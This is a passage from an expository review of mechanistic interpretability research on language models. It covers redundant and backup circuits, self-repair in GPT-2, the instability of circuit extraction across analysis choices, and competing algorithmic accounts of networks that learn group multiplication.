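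Both findings can be true because several circuits can each be sufficient for a behaviour and still share a part that the behaviour requires. Suppose the input feeds A, and A feeds both B and C, either of which can produce the output. Then A with B and A with C are both sufficient circuits, but removing A destroys the behaviour. In the animacy circuits, the connection from the input to the first MLP block ranks near the top and is a plausible candidate for A. The same connection begins the three-connection circuit in GPT-2.

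The form of ablation also matters. Punzo and colleagues inserted activations from a sentence with the opposite answer, rather than just deleting information. At a connection so close to the input, this is almost the same as changing the verb in the prompt, so the wrong verb would reach later pathways however many there were.

The findings would conflict only if a circuit that avoided all 20 connections could still perform the animacy task. Punzo and colleagues' second search was a fair attempt to find one, but it ranked connections individually, so it could have missed a set that works only in combination. They acknowledge that a different objective or a larger set might reveal a backup circuit. Training a mask with those 20 connections forbidden would be a stronger test, but neither group reports doing this.

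### Found in the model, or built by the search?

The most serious objection to Chen and colleagues' result is that a mask search may build a working circuit out of the model's parts instead of finding one the model uses. Even untrained networks contain subnetworks that perform well. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) explains why with a counting argument. If each of S subnetworks has a probability *q* of resembling a good trained network, the probability that none does is about (1 − *q*)^S. If *q* is one in a billion and S is ten billion, this probability is about 0.00005.

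In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) found subnetworks that could translate inside a transformer with random weights. They left the weights unchanged and trained only masks that selected which ones to use. With word representations from a trained model, the masked network reached 98% of a small trained transformer's score on one translation benchmark and 92% of a larger one's on another. The random network was not translating before the masks were trained.

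The comparison has limits. Shen and colleagues could switch individual weights on and off, which allows far more freedom than choosing among 32,500 connections between trained components, but translation is also much harder than choosing between two names.

Some of Chen and colleagues' figures suggest that the search constructs circuits rather than finding existing ones. Removing the first circuit from GPT-2 leaves about 31,300 connections, including 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289. The second circuit is always right when it runs alone, but the remaining network is right only 46% of the time. Either the second circuit needs the 96 connections it shares with the first, or the other remaining connections interfere with it. If they interfere, the search succeeded partly by switching them off, and the second circuit could not do the task independently inside the model. This weakens the claim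 that all the circuits already support the task in normal operation, which is how Chen and colleagues distinguish them from backup heads that take over only after damage.

The three-connection circuit is even more suspicious. Wang and colleagues had classed its attention head among those that make the right answer less likely. The circuit also cuts the inputs that determine where the head attends, so the head must spread its attention evenly. If the head still lowers the score of every name it reads, it lowers "John" more than "Mary" because "John" occurs twice. The circuit would then get the right answer from a head that normally makes that answer less likely.

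Other results suggest that masks do pick out parts the model uses. Bhaskar and colleagues removed each connection of a circuit, first from the circuit and then from the full model. Every connection that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit, although some mattered a little to the circuit and not at all to the model. *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (2023) used masks to find weights whose removal makes GPT-2 small lose particular facts. Removing only the weights that different searches had in common did not harm the model's knowledge of those facts, but removing all the weights that any search selected did more harm than removing a single subnetwork. This test damages the full model instead of running a fragment alone, so it is good evidence that each search found some of the weights the model uses for those facts.

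*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trained transformers with most of their weights set to zero, which should make them easier to interpret, and then pruned them to small circuits for narrow tasks. A later post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated the main results but found evidence that the circuits do not match the model's "true computations".

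Three controls would help to settle whether GPT-2 has several separate circuits for one task. The simplest is to run the same search on a network that cannot do the task. The ACDC paper tested its own methods this way, using a trained model with shuffled weights. It argued that a method that still found a working circuit there would probably report false parts of circuits elsewhere. *Break It Down* (2023) repeated its mask training on randomly initialised models for the same reason. Chen and colleagues report no such control, so we don't know how many accurate circuits their search would find in an untrained GPT-2.

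A second control uses networks whose circuit is known in advance. Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning on two small transformers compiled from programs, and it recovered both circuits exactly. But these networks had only two and three layers, and there were few ways for a search to build a different circuit from them.

The third control would test each circuit within the full GPT-2 model. Researchers would run the model on one sentence, but replace the signals along the first circuit's connections with those from a sentence that has a different answer. They would then do the same for the second circuit. If both circuits carry the answer in normal operation, each replacement should move the output towards the other sentence's answer, and move it further than replacing a random set of connections of the same size would. Chen and colleagues ablated the three shared connections in the full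 model, but they do not report this test for the two large circuits.

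## What part do backup components and self-repair play?

When researchers ablate part of a language model, later parts often change their output and make up for some of the loss, which is called *self-repair*. This affects the number of valid circuits because nearly every circuit test ablates something. If a pathway contributes only when another is missing, it will pass as a circuit in a test that ablates everything else, even though it adds nothing to the model's ordinary output.

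### How researchers found self-repair

Wang and colleagues found self-repair while checking their GPT-2 circuit for the "Mary and John" task. Three name mover heads in the circuit copy "Mary" to the output. When the researchers ablated all three by replacing their outputs with averages, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads started copying the name. They selected the eight with the most direct influence after the ablation and called them *backup name mover heads*. Before the ablation, four of the eight had closely resembled name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had copied "John".

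McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in Google DeepMind's 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. Using 1,209 factual prompts, they ablated one whole layer at a time by replacing its activations with those from other prompts. They then measured each later layer's *direct effect*, which is how much its output raises the score of the model's top answer without passing through other components. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer sometimes had a larger direct effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost score.

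Copy suppression explains part of the effect in GPT-2. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies one of the heads that make the right name less likely. On ordinary web text, if earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, this head attends to the word and lowers its score. After "All's fair in love and", it makes "love" less likely, which makes "war" more likely. On the name task, removing the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary" that reaches this head, so the head suppresses "Mary" less. The two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair that followed the removal of the name movers. Backup heads instead attend to a name less while the name movers are copying it, and more once the name movers are gone.

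In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads in several families of models, using ordinary training text rather than narrow tasks. They defined self-repair as the change in the right answer's score minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and its removal lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the score ended up higher than before the ablation. Some of the repair came from a few neurons that normally cancel part of the head's output, but these neurons differed between prompts.

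Another part came from normalisation. Just before the output, the model divides its running total by a number S that measures the total's size. Removing a head that agrees with the other components shrinks the total, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains counts for more:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

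Suppose the original score is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, even though no later head or neuron has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough guide, that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. The amount also depends on how the head is ablated. They found that setting the output of one Pythia-160M head to zero shrank the total on all the words where the head's direct effect was largest, while substituting an activation from other text shrank it on 91% of them.

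### Three kinds of redundancy

Self-repair is one of several ways a network can keep working after losing a part. Suppose two pathways, A and B, contribute *a* and *b* to the model's preference for "Mary", and the intact model's score *y* is 2.

- **Both active:** *a* and *b* are both 2, and the output is the larger one, *y* = max(*a*, *b*). This is the numerical version of the earlier OR network.
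- **Backup:** *a* is 2, and B makes up any shortfall in A, so *b* = 2 − *a* and *y* = *a* + *b*.
- **Partial contributions:** *a* and *b* are both 1, and *y* = *a* + *b*.

Ablating a pathway sets its contribution to zero. With only two pathways, ablating B is the same experiment as keeping only A.

| | Both active | Backup | Partial contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact values of *a* and *b* | 2 and 2 | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
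| Score with A ablated (only B kept) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Score with B ablated (only A kept) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Score with both ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score with A ablated and B held at its intact value | 2 | 0 | 1 |

A researcher who ablates one pathway at a time and keeps those that matter would keep neither pathway in the first two cases and both in the third. Ablating both together reveals the redundancy in the first two cases, because the joint loss is 2 although the separate losses are zero. In the third case, where each pathway contributes part of the output, the joint loss is the sum of the separate losses.

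Suppose the researcher accepts a circuit only if it gets the full score of 2. With two active pathways or a backup, {A}, {B} and {A, B} all pass, but with partial contributions, only {A, B} passes. If a circuit needs only a positive score, meaning that "Mary" scores higher than "John", all three circuits pass in every case. So partial contributions produce several valid circuits only when the standard is loose, as with many of Yavuz's interchangeable groups of neurons.

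Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use a similar classification, with OR gates for alternatives and ADDER gates for contributions that sum. They also include AND gates, which need both inputs and so provide no redundancy. They trace incomplete circuits to OR gates, because standard search methods often find only some of an OR gate's inputs, as ACDC did in its toy model.

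The ordinary ablation tests give the same results whether A and B are both active or B is only a backup. If both are active, B carries the answer whenever the model runs, but if B is a backup, the circuit {B} describes a computation that happens only after A is removed. The test in the last row of the table distinguishes the two cases because it holds B at its intact value, which prevents B from responding to the loss of A. The low-overlap circuits that Chen and colleagues found in 2026 would need this kind of test, since switching off the rest of the model could activate a backup.

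### Where GPT-2's backup heads fit

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran this test on GPT-2 small in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three name movers reduced the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the name movers and the eight backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, so the heads are not just partial contributors. When the researchers removed the name movers but held the backup heads at their outputs from the intact model, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. The backup heads' response to the damage therefore helps preserve the behaviour, but it is not the only reason the behaviour survives, because a logit difference of about 1.7 remained without it.

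However, the backup heads were already contributing before the ablation. Their combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68 when the name movers were removed, so they are partly ordinary contributors and partly backups.

Gong and colleagues prove that a completely idle backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component if researchers look only at its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone. They therefore measured the effect of ablating each head once with the name movers present and once with them removed, and ranked heads by the increase. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they replaced the name movers in this test with groups of three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure was about 40%, which is no better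 than guessing.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether these heads "switch on" at all. Instead of deleting two of the name movers, they changed the heads' signal in steps. They labelled the steps with a number λ, which is 1 for the intact signal, 0 for a signal that favours neither name, and −1 for the signal from a prompt with the names exchanged. For seven of the ten later heads they examined, the contribution followed a straight line,

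contribution = baseline + γλ,

with a negative slope γ. The weaker the name movers' signal, the more these heads supported the right name. A head that switched on only after serious damage would have shown no change at first and then a rise. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair comes from a connection that is always active. The backup rule in the table is also a straight line: B reads A's output all the time, and *b* is zero only because *a* happens to be 2.

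The seven heads were five of the backups, one remaining name mover and the main copy-suppression head, whose slope of −0.89 was seven times as steep as the next steepest. Two other backup heads showed no clear response. The intermediate steps don't establish that the relationship is exactly linear, since a slight curve might fit them just as well. But a gradual response agrees with Gong and colleagues' finding that the backup heads' contribution grew as the researchers removed more name movers.

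Both teams also found that normalisation plays a smaller role in these responses. When Gong and colleagues held normalisation fixed, the backup heads kept about 80% of the increase in their ablation effect. In a separate true-or-false task on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Ahmad and colleagues attributed at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation. Their result is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's 30% because they reversed a signal instead of deleting it, and a reversal doesn't necessarily shrink the running total.

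### Compensation without a second pathway

Some compensation comes from components that cannot perform the task themselves. Suppose component A adds 2 to the score and a later head subtracts 1.4 in response, for a total of 0.6. Ablating A also removes the suppression, so the score falls by 0.6 instead of 2. Copy suppression and normalisation can therefore make an ablation look harmless without adding another valid circuit.

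Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured these sources separately on the name task in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, they ablated the ten heads that contributed most to copying the right name. The rest of the network made up for 0.97 logits of the loss. Weaker copy suppression supplied 0.32 of this and normalisation about 0.14. The remaining 0.51 was the net change in all the other heads and MLP layers, the only part that could include an alternative pathway.

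They also compared six Pythia models, ablating enough heads in each to remove 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The model with 410 million parameters compensated completely, and its score rose slightly. The model with 12 billion lost 0.38 of the 0.5. One reason is that before ablation the small model suppressed the right name by 25% of its normal logit difference, compared with 5% in the large one, so it had more suppression to release. It is too early to conclude that large models have fewer spare pathways, because these results cover one task and McGrath and colleagues found strong compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model when they ablated whole layers during factual recall.

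### Why redundancy develops

Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout and still repaired itself. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models trained without dropout. So self-repair doesn't require dropout, although dropout may have strengthened it in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates might occasionally break components, and that this "natural dropout" would reward robustness in the same way.

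Rushing and Nanda discuss another possibility, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer refines a draft answer held in the running total by reducing its remaining error. Several heads might then be able to copy a name, and the earliest would usually do so and leave a signal that the name had been copied. It fits this account that the backup heads copy names in some ordinary text, and that they start copying names on this task when researchers give them the input that the name movers receive. But Rushing and Nanda noticed that some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous word, did not seem to be repaired, so the hypothesis probably doesn't apply to every kind of head.

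Copy suppression may have a function unrelated to repairing damage. Removing the direct effect of GPT-2's main suppressing head changed the model from slightly overconfident to underconfident. If the head developed in training because it improves confidence, self-repair is a side effect. Repair from normalisation is also a side effect, because it results from dividing by a smaller total.

Some redundancy may also appear only because the task studied is narrow. Wang and colleagues thought training was unlikely to favour two identical modules, but two heads with different jobs across all text could do the same thing on one sentence pattern. These explanations could all be true, and the evidence comes mostly from existing models that differ in many ways besides dropout.

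### Does a backup belong in the explanation?

On one view, an explanation of normal behaviour should include only the components that contribute to it. In the table's backup case, B adds nothing to the intact model's score, so a description of how the model picks "Mary" can leave it out. Rushing and Nanda note that ablation can produce combinations of activations that no input would produce and that the model was not trained to handle. A component's behaviour in that state may reveal little about its usual role, which is a reason for caution about evidence from damaged models.

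The other answer is that a causal explanation should also predict what happens when someone intervenes. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion tests for this, and {A} fails it if B can replace A. Gong and colleagues applied the criterion to GPT-2 by removing the name movers. The gap between the full model's response and the circuit's was 0.47 for a circuit without the backup heads and 0.30 for Wang and colleagues' full circuit. Gong and colleagues reduced the gap to 0.24 by adding the eight heads that ranked highest in their own search to the circuit without backups.

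The two answers address different lists of questions, in the sense defined in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. An explanation can leave out an idle backup if every question is about an undamaged model on ordinary prompts, but it must include the backup if the questions also cover ablations. Anyone who plans to remove a dangerous mechanism has to ask about ablations.

Even the narrower list should include most of what researchers know about GPT-2's backup heads, because these heads already contribute 0.57 on ordinary prompts. The disagreement is only about whether to include the rise to 1.68 under ablation. An explanation of the intact model can state the heads' usual contribution, but one that also covers ablations needs a rule for how that contribution changes as the name movers' signal weakens.

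## Do two different circuits mean two different mechanisms?

Two researchers who report different circuits for the same task may have found two mechanisms, or they may have used too few examples or asked different questions. Two studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits that differed widely in their connections, and concluded that all 75 carry out the same computation. Mahale extracted thousands of circuits for the "Mary and John" task under different analysis settings, and concluded that the circuits are not interchangeable.

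### Four causes of disagreement

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four problems that researchers often group together as fragility.

| Cause | What happens | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy estimation | The scores behind an explanation come from too few examples or a rough approximation | Results converge with more examples and exact measurements |
| Poor fit | None of the allowed explanations describes the network well | Even the best one has a high error |
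| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | The tie persists with unlimited data |
| A claim beyond the measurement | Researchers measure one thing and make a claim about another | The conflict disappears once they say exactly what they measured |

The last problem occurs, for example, when someone shows that a simple classifier can read a concept from a network's activations and then claims that the network uses the concept. Of the four problems, only non-identifiability leaves rival explanations that answer the same question equally well. The other three can also produce circuits with little overlap, so low overlap alone doesn't show which problem is the cause.

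### How much of the variation is noise?

Many circuit-finding programs score each connection on a set of prompts, average the scores and keep the highest-ranking connections. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how unstable this procedure is. When they calculated each connection's exact effect on individual prompts in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation was often about half the average. With one of the faster methods that estimate these effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

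Averaging removes much of this noise. The error of an average over *n* independent prompts is the standard deviation divided by √*n*, so with 100 prompts, a standard deviation of 50% leaves an error of about 5%. But if many connections score close to the cut-off, even a small error can change which ones the program keeps. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the prompts and reran a gradient-based search, pairs of the resulting circuits shared an average of 56% of the connections found in either circuit. Méloux and colleagues note that this instability is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it, because some of the instability might disappear with more data or better approximations.

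Changing the search settings had even larger effects, but poor fit is a likely cause. The researchers compared seven combinations of settings on the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. On the "Mary and John" task, one circuit shared only one connection with the most typical of the seven. These circuits had only 3 to 12 connections, and their answers differed from the full model's on at least 69% of prompts, so they can hardly count as rival explanations of the model's behaviour on this task.

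On a task about completing a range of years, most of the circuits differed from the model on only about 20% of prompts, and the overlap with the typical circuit was as low as 9%. This looks more like a real case of different circuits fitting the model equally well, except that five of the seven had the same error to two decimal places despite having different connections. The same five also had identical errors on the "Mary and John" task. That could happen if all five were too small to affect the output much, so that it depended mainly on the activations the researchers had substituted for the rest of the model.

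### When the test determines the circuit

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) had already shown, in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, that the form of ablation can change which circuit is correct. Wang and colleagues had found a circuit for the "Mary and John" task with a faithfulness of 87%. When Miller and colleagues re-examined that circuit, ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised its typical score well above 100%, and some other combinations of choices of method gave scores below 0%.

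Even the order of averaging changes the resulting percentage. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 1 and 4, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2 / 2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 200% and 50%, which average to 125%.

Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries only each character's position, which is the same for every input. Replacing its signal with the signal from another input therefore changes nothing, so that test leaves the connection out of the circuit. The connection is included if the test instead sets the signal to zero, because that destroys the position information.

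Both circuits are correct, and nobody disputes how the program works. Three automated methods had seemed to recover this circuit imperfectly because they searched with one form of ablation while the answer key was based on the other. When both used the same form, all three methods recovered the circuit exactly. In language models, the choice of ablation also determines whether a circuit for the "Mary and John" task must include the parts that make the model output a name at all, or only those that determine which name. Researchers who report two such circuits as competing accounts of "the mechanism" claim more than their measurements show.

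### Seventy-five circuits for copying a word

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task and the search method (ACDC) fixed and varied only the input words. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model had to continue with the target. In four conditions, all the words came from one frequency band, based on how often they appeared in the models' training text. A fifth condition mixed the bands. The researchers ran ACDC three times per condition, with new prompts each time, on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

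Most of the variation between circuits had nothing to do with word frequency. In the largest model, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped by 38.5%, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands, and the gap was similarly small in the other four models. The low overlap between bands had at first made the models seem to process rare and common words differently. The scores had given the same impression, because circuits found with rarer words scored 92% on more common words, while circuits found with more common words scored only 72% on rarer ones.

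The researchers then tested whether the connections found for only one band do something special for that band. They started with the connections common to all five conditions, added those unique to one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on every band:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other bands / gain on the band's own words.

An efficiency near 100% means that the added connections help with all words about equally. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and 73 on the others, an efficiency of 97%. The lowest efficiency was 81%, in the smallest model. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

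In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the connections common to all five lacked. The common connections also involved most of the heads known to copy repeated text. Some of these heads attend to the previous word, and others, called induction heads, use that information to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it.

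A second set of 75 circuits, for choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a noun, gave similar results, with efficiency between 94% and 99% in the main comparison. Unlike in the first set, circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger.

As a positive control, to check that the tests could detect different mechanisms, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the model had to either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Six models learned both rules and implemented them in separate parts of the network. Ablating attention heads in the later layers harmed copying but not table recall, and ablating MLP blocks did the reverse. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79%, and those for different rules by 21%. The transfer efficiency between rules was about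 −6%, so connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

The study also shows that a loose evaluation can hide differences between circuits. Many researchers keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit includes at least one of them. For the connections common to all five conditions, this raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. Accuracy in the largest model rose from about 12% to about 97%, so almost all of the apparent success there came from connections outside the circuit.

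### Does transfer establish a single mechanism?

The transfer results are good evidence that these models have no separate copying mechanism for rare words, but weaker evidence that they have only one copying mechanism. In the OR network from the first section, {A} and {B} place the computation in different nodes, yet each would transfer perfectly to inputs on which a researcher had found the other. The positive control had two different rules, so it didn't test whether the method can detect two routes that follow the same rule.

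The shared connections are better evidence of a common mechanism, but in the largest model, those common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. The rest depended on connections that were replaced by others in at least one circuit. Relaxing the requirement to three of the five conditions recovers the performance, but the resulting set could include two alternative routes. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence directly supports unstable extraction and several equivalent subgraphs, but doesn't establish that the model contains several independent pathways. They suggest that ablating several circuits together would help to decide this.

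They also ran interchange interventions, replacing the activations at the final word of one prompt with those from another prompt. In the four larger models, the output followed the second prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts were in the same band. However, these figures come from the layer where the swap worked best, which was the last layer in three of the five models and close to it in the other two. By then the model has nearly finished computing its answer, so the swap would succeed even if the model had computed that answer differently in different bands.

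### Thousands of ways to analyse one behaviour

Mahale instead kept the model (GPT-2 small) and task fixed and varied the analysis. The study combined different choices of search method, ablation, replacement prompts, metric, size threshold, wording and random seed, all taken from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim about which layers dominate and how widely the circuit is spread.

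The most common claim, from 41% of the combinations, was a widely spread circuit mainly in the early layers. The second most common, from 28%, was a sparse circuit mainly in the late layers. Two random combinations gave different claims 73% of the time. Using a single metric throughout reduced this more than standardising any other part of the analysis, but only to 59%. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and removed size from the claim, 27% of pairs still gave different claims. Mahale uses these results to propose a rule for when companies may file such claims with regulators.

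The median overlap is only 4% partly because the circuits varied so much in size, from 10 to 10,000 connections. A circuit with 10 connections can't overlap by more than 0.1% with one that has 10,000, even if the larger one contains all 10. Based on the number of circuits Mahale reports at each size, nearly half of all pairs differ too much in size to overlap by more than 4%.

Mahale also considered the possibility that the circuits differ only on paper, as Bayat Makou and colleagues had concluded about theirs. If they were interchangeable, they should succeed and fail on the same sentences. Any two circuits agreed on 60% of sentences, in the sense that both were right or both were wrong. But two circuits that are often right will agree often by chance, so Mahale used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

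κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Here it was 0.015, and it was still only 0.016 to 0.047 when Mahale compared circuits of the same size. Mahale therefore concluded that the circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

### Do the two studies really conflict?

Many of Mahale's circuits fail at the task. About a third of the usable combinations produced circuits with only ten connections, and the smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, about what guessing between two names would achieve. Two people tossing coins would also have a kappa of about 0, but that isn't evidence that they have different methods for finding the right name. Poor fit is a simpler explanation for these circuits' disagreement than rival mechanisms.

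Ten-connection circuits also account for about 87% of the disagreements between circuits of equal size, with each size weighted by its number of pairs. Among these circuits, 45% of pairs gave different claims, while circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections all gave the same claim.

The selection rule helps explain why so many weak circuits passed. Over half of the usable combinations relied on a metric called comprehensiveness, which usually measures how much performance falls when researchers remove the circuit. A few connections can pass that test because the model needs them, even if they can't do the task alone. The rule rejected almost no combinations that used this metric, but it rejected 78% of those that used sufficiency, which usually measures how well the circuit performs alone. By contrast, in the four larger Pythia models, every circuit that Bayat Makou and colleagues tested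 on its own band kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy.

Kappa has a different weakness for the most accurate circuits, which were right about 95% of the time. Suppose two circuits each fail on 5 of 100 sentences. If they share no failures, they agree on 90 sentences and kappa is −0.05. If they share one, they agree on 92 and kappa is 0.16. Kappa therefore depends on a handful of mistakes and doesn't measure how the circuits get the other sentences right. Two circuits could use the same mechanism but make unrelated errors, and their kappa would be close to 0.

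The circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues consider equivalent also have low kappas. In their four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, but kappa was 0.15 to 0.27 for pairs from different bands and near 0 for pairs from the same band. If a kappa near 0 ruled out a shared mechanism, it would also rule one out for these same-band pairs.

Oddly, circuits from the same band agreed less than circuits from different bands, possibly because same-band circuits came from separate runs, each with its own prompts. If the comparison matched the tenth prompt of one run with the tenth of another, kappa would be near 0 regardless of what the circuits did. Mahale reused the same measures of agreement, and the random seed in that study also determined which prompts the program sampled. Scoring every circuit on the same set of sentences would rule out this problem.

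The strongest evidence for Mahale's conclusion comes from the 1,888 combinations that produced circuits with 50 to 2,000 connections. In this range, 43% to 58% of pairs of equal-sized circuits led to different claims, so the disagreement isn't confined to the smallest circuits. But the combinations used different forms of ablation, which Miller and colleagues showed can change the question being answered. The claims are also coarse. A single mechanism can start in the early layers and finish in the late ones, so a circuit that captures more of its start and one that captures more of its end will lead to claims that sound contradictory.

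The two studies are therefore compatible. One found different circuits when the input words changed, but no detectable change in the computation. The other showed that changing the analysis can produce claims that a second analyst might not reproduce. Neither result shows how many mechanisms GPT-2 has for the "Mary and John" task. A better test would compare only accurate circuits, using the same ablation and sentences for each, and then run stronger causal tests in the intact model.

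### Comparing mechanisms without describing them

All these comparisons use connections, answers or short claims as substitutes for the mechanism itself. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a more direct comparison that tests whether two models follow the same algorithm without anyone having to state it. The paper defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

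Nobody can list all those networks, so the test samples them:

1. Take model 1 and alter components outside its circuit. The altered copy should still follow the same algorithm.
2. Check whether the copy's activations are more similar to those of model 1 or model 2, where similarity means how well a linear transformation can convert one set of activations into the other.
3. Do the same with an altered copy of model 2, and repeat the whole procedure many times.

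If both models follow the same algorithm, a copy should resemble its own original more closely only about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If copies always resemble their own originals more closely, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers they had programmed by hand to check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their six algorithms sorted the list and two counted its entries. With 100 variants of each, the average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. On the "Mary and John" task, earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits. The scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

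The method compares separate models, and applying it to two circuits in one model would raise new problems. Its first step requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, but those components differ between the two circuits. The method also compares algorithms rather than locations. In the OR network, altering B while keeping A preserves the same information as altering A while keeping B, but in a different place, and a linear transformation can convert one set of activations into the other. The method would therefore probably score {A} and {B} as equivalent. That is the right answer for someone who wants to know what the network computes, but not for someone who wants to disable the behaviour.

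## Can two different algorithms describe the same network?

Unlike Sun and Toneva's test, most explanations state an algorithm, and two teams can publish different algorithms for the same kind of network. This happened with small networks trained to multiply the elements of a group, a mathematical structure that covers both card shuffles and addition on a clock face. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks multiply matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and concluded that the networks sort shuffles into sets called cosets. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then found structure that both teams had missed.

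### Two ways to combine shuffles

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into an element of the set. One element changes nothing, every element has an inverse that undoes it, and how a longer combination is bracketed makes no difference. For example, the 120 ways to shuffle five cards form a group called S₅, because one shuffle followed by another always amounts to a single shuffle. The networks in dispute mostly learned S₅. They received two shuffles and had to output the combined one, using one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons.

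Chughtai and colleagues' account uses *representations*. A representation assigns a matrix to each element, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. For S₃, label the corners of an equilateral triangle 1, 2 and 3. Each shuffle is then a rotation or a reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix can describe. This representation is *irreducible*, meaning that it doesn't split into smaller ones. Another irreducible representation, called the sign, assigns 1 to shuffles made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

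1. Look up the matrices of the two inputs.
2. Multiply them.
3. For each candidate answer, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes the candidate, and use the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) as the candidate's score.

The right candidate undoes the product exactly, which leaves the matrix that changes nothing. That matrix has the largest trace.

Stander and colleagues' account uses *subgroups*, which are groups contained in a larger group. In S₃, the two shuffles that leave the card in position 3 in place form a subgroup. Following each of them with a swap of positions 1 and 3 gives a *coset*, which here contains the two shuffles that move the card from position 3 to position 1. There are nine such sets, one for each pair of starting and finishing positions.

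A neuron can test whether the combined shuffle belongs to one of them. Take the set that moves a card from position 1 to position 3. The first shuffle moves the card in position 1 to some position *p*, and the second fills position 3 from some position *q*. The combined shuffle moves the card from 1 to 3 exactly when *p* = *q*. Suppose the three positions have the values 1, 0 and −1, and the neuron computes

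ReLU(value of *q* − value of *p*).

The neuron outputs 0 when *p* = *q*. If it outputs a positive number, the combined shuffle can't move the card from 1 to 3, so the network lowers the score of every candidate that does. Half of the mismatches between *p* and *q* give a negative number, which ReLU turns into 0, so other neurons have to detect those.

The two algorithms have different steps, but on S₃ their ideal versions give equivalent scores.

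| Candidate | Trace | Cards it places correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 2 | 3 |
| Differs from it by one swap | 0 | 1 |
| Differs from it by moving all three cards | −1 | 0 |

The trace is always one less than the number of correct cards. A network's probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so no test of the outputs could tell these ideal versions apart.

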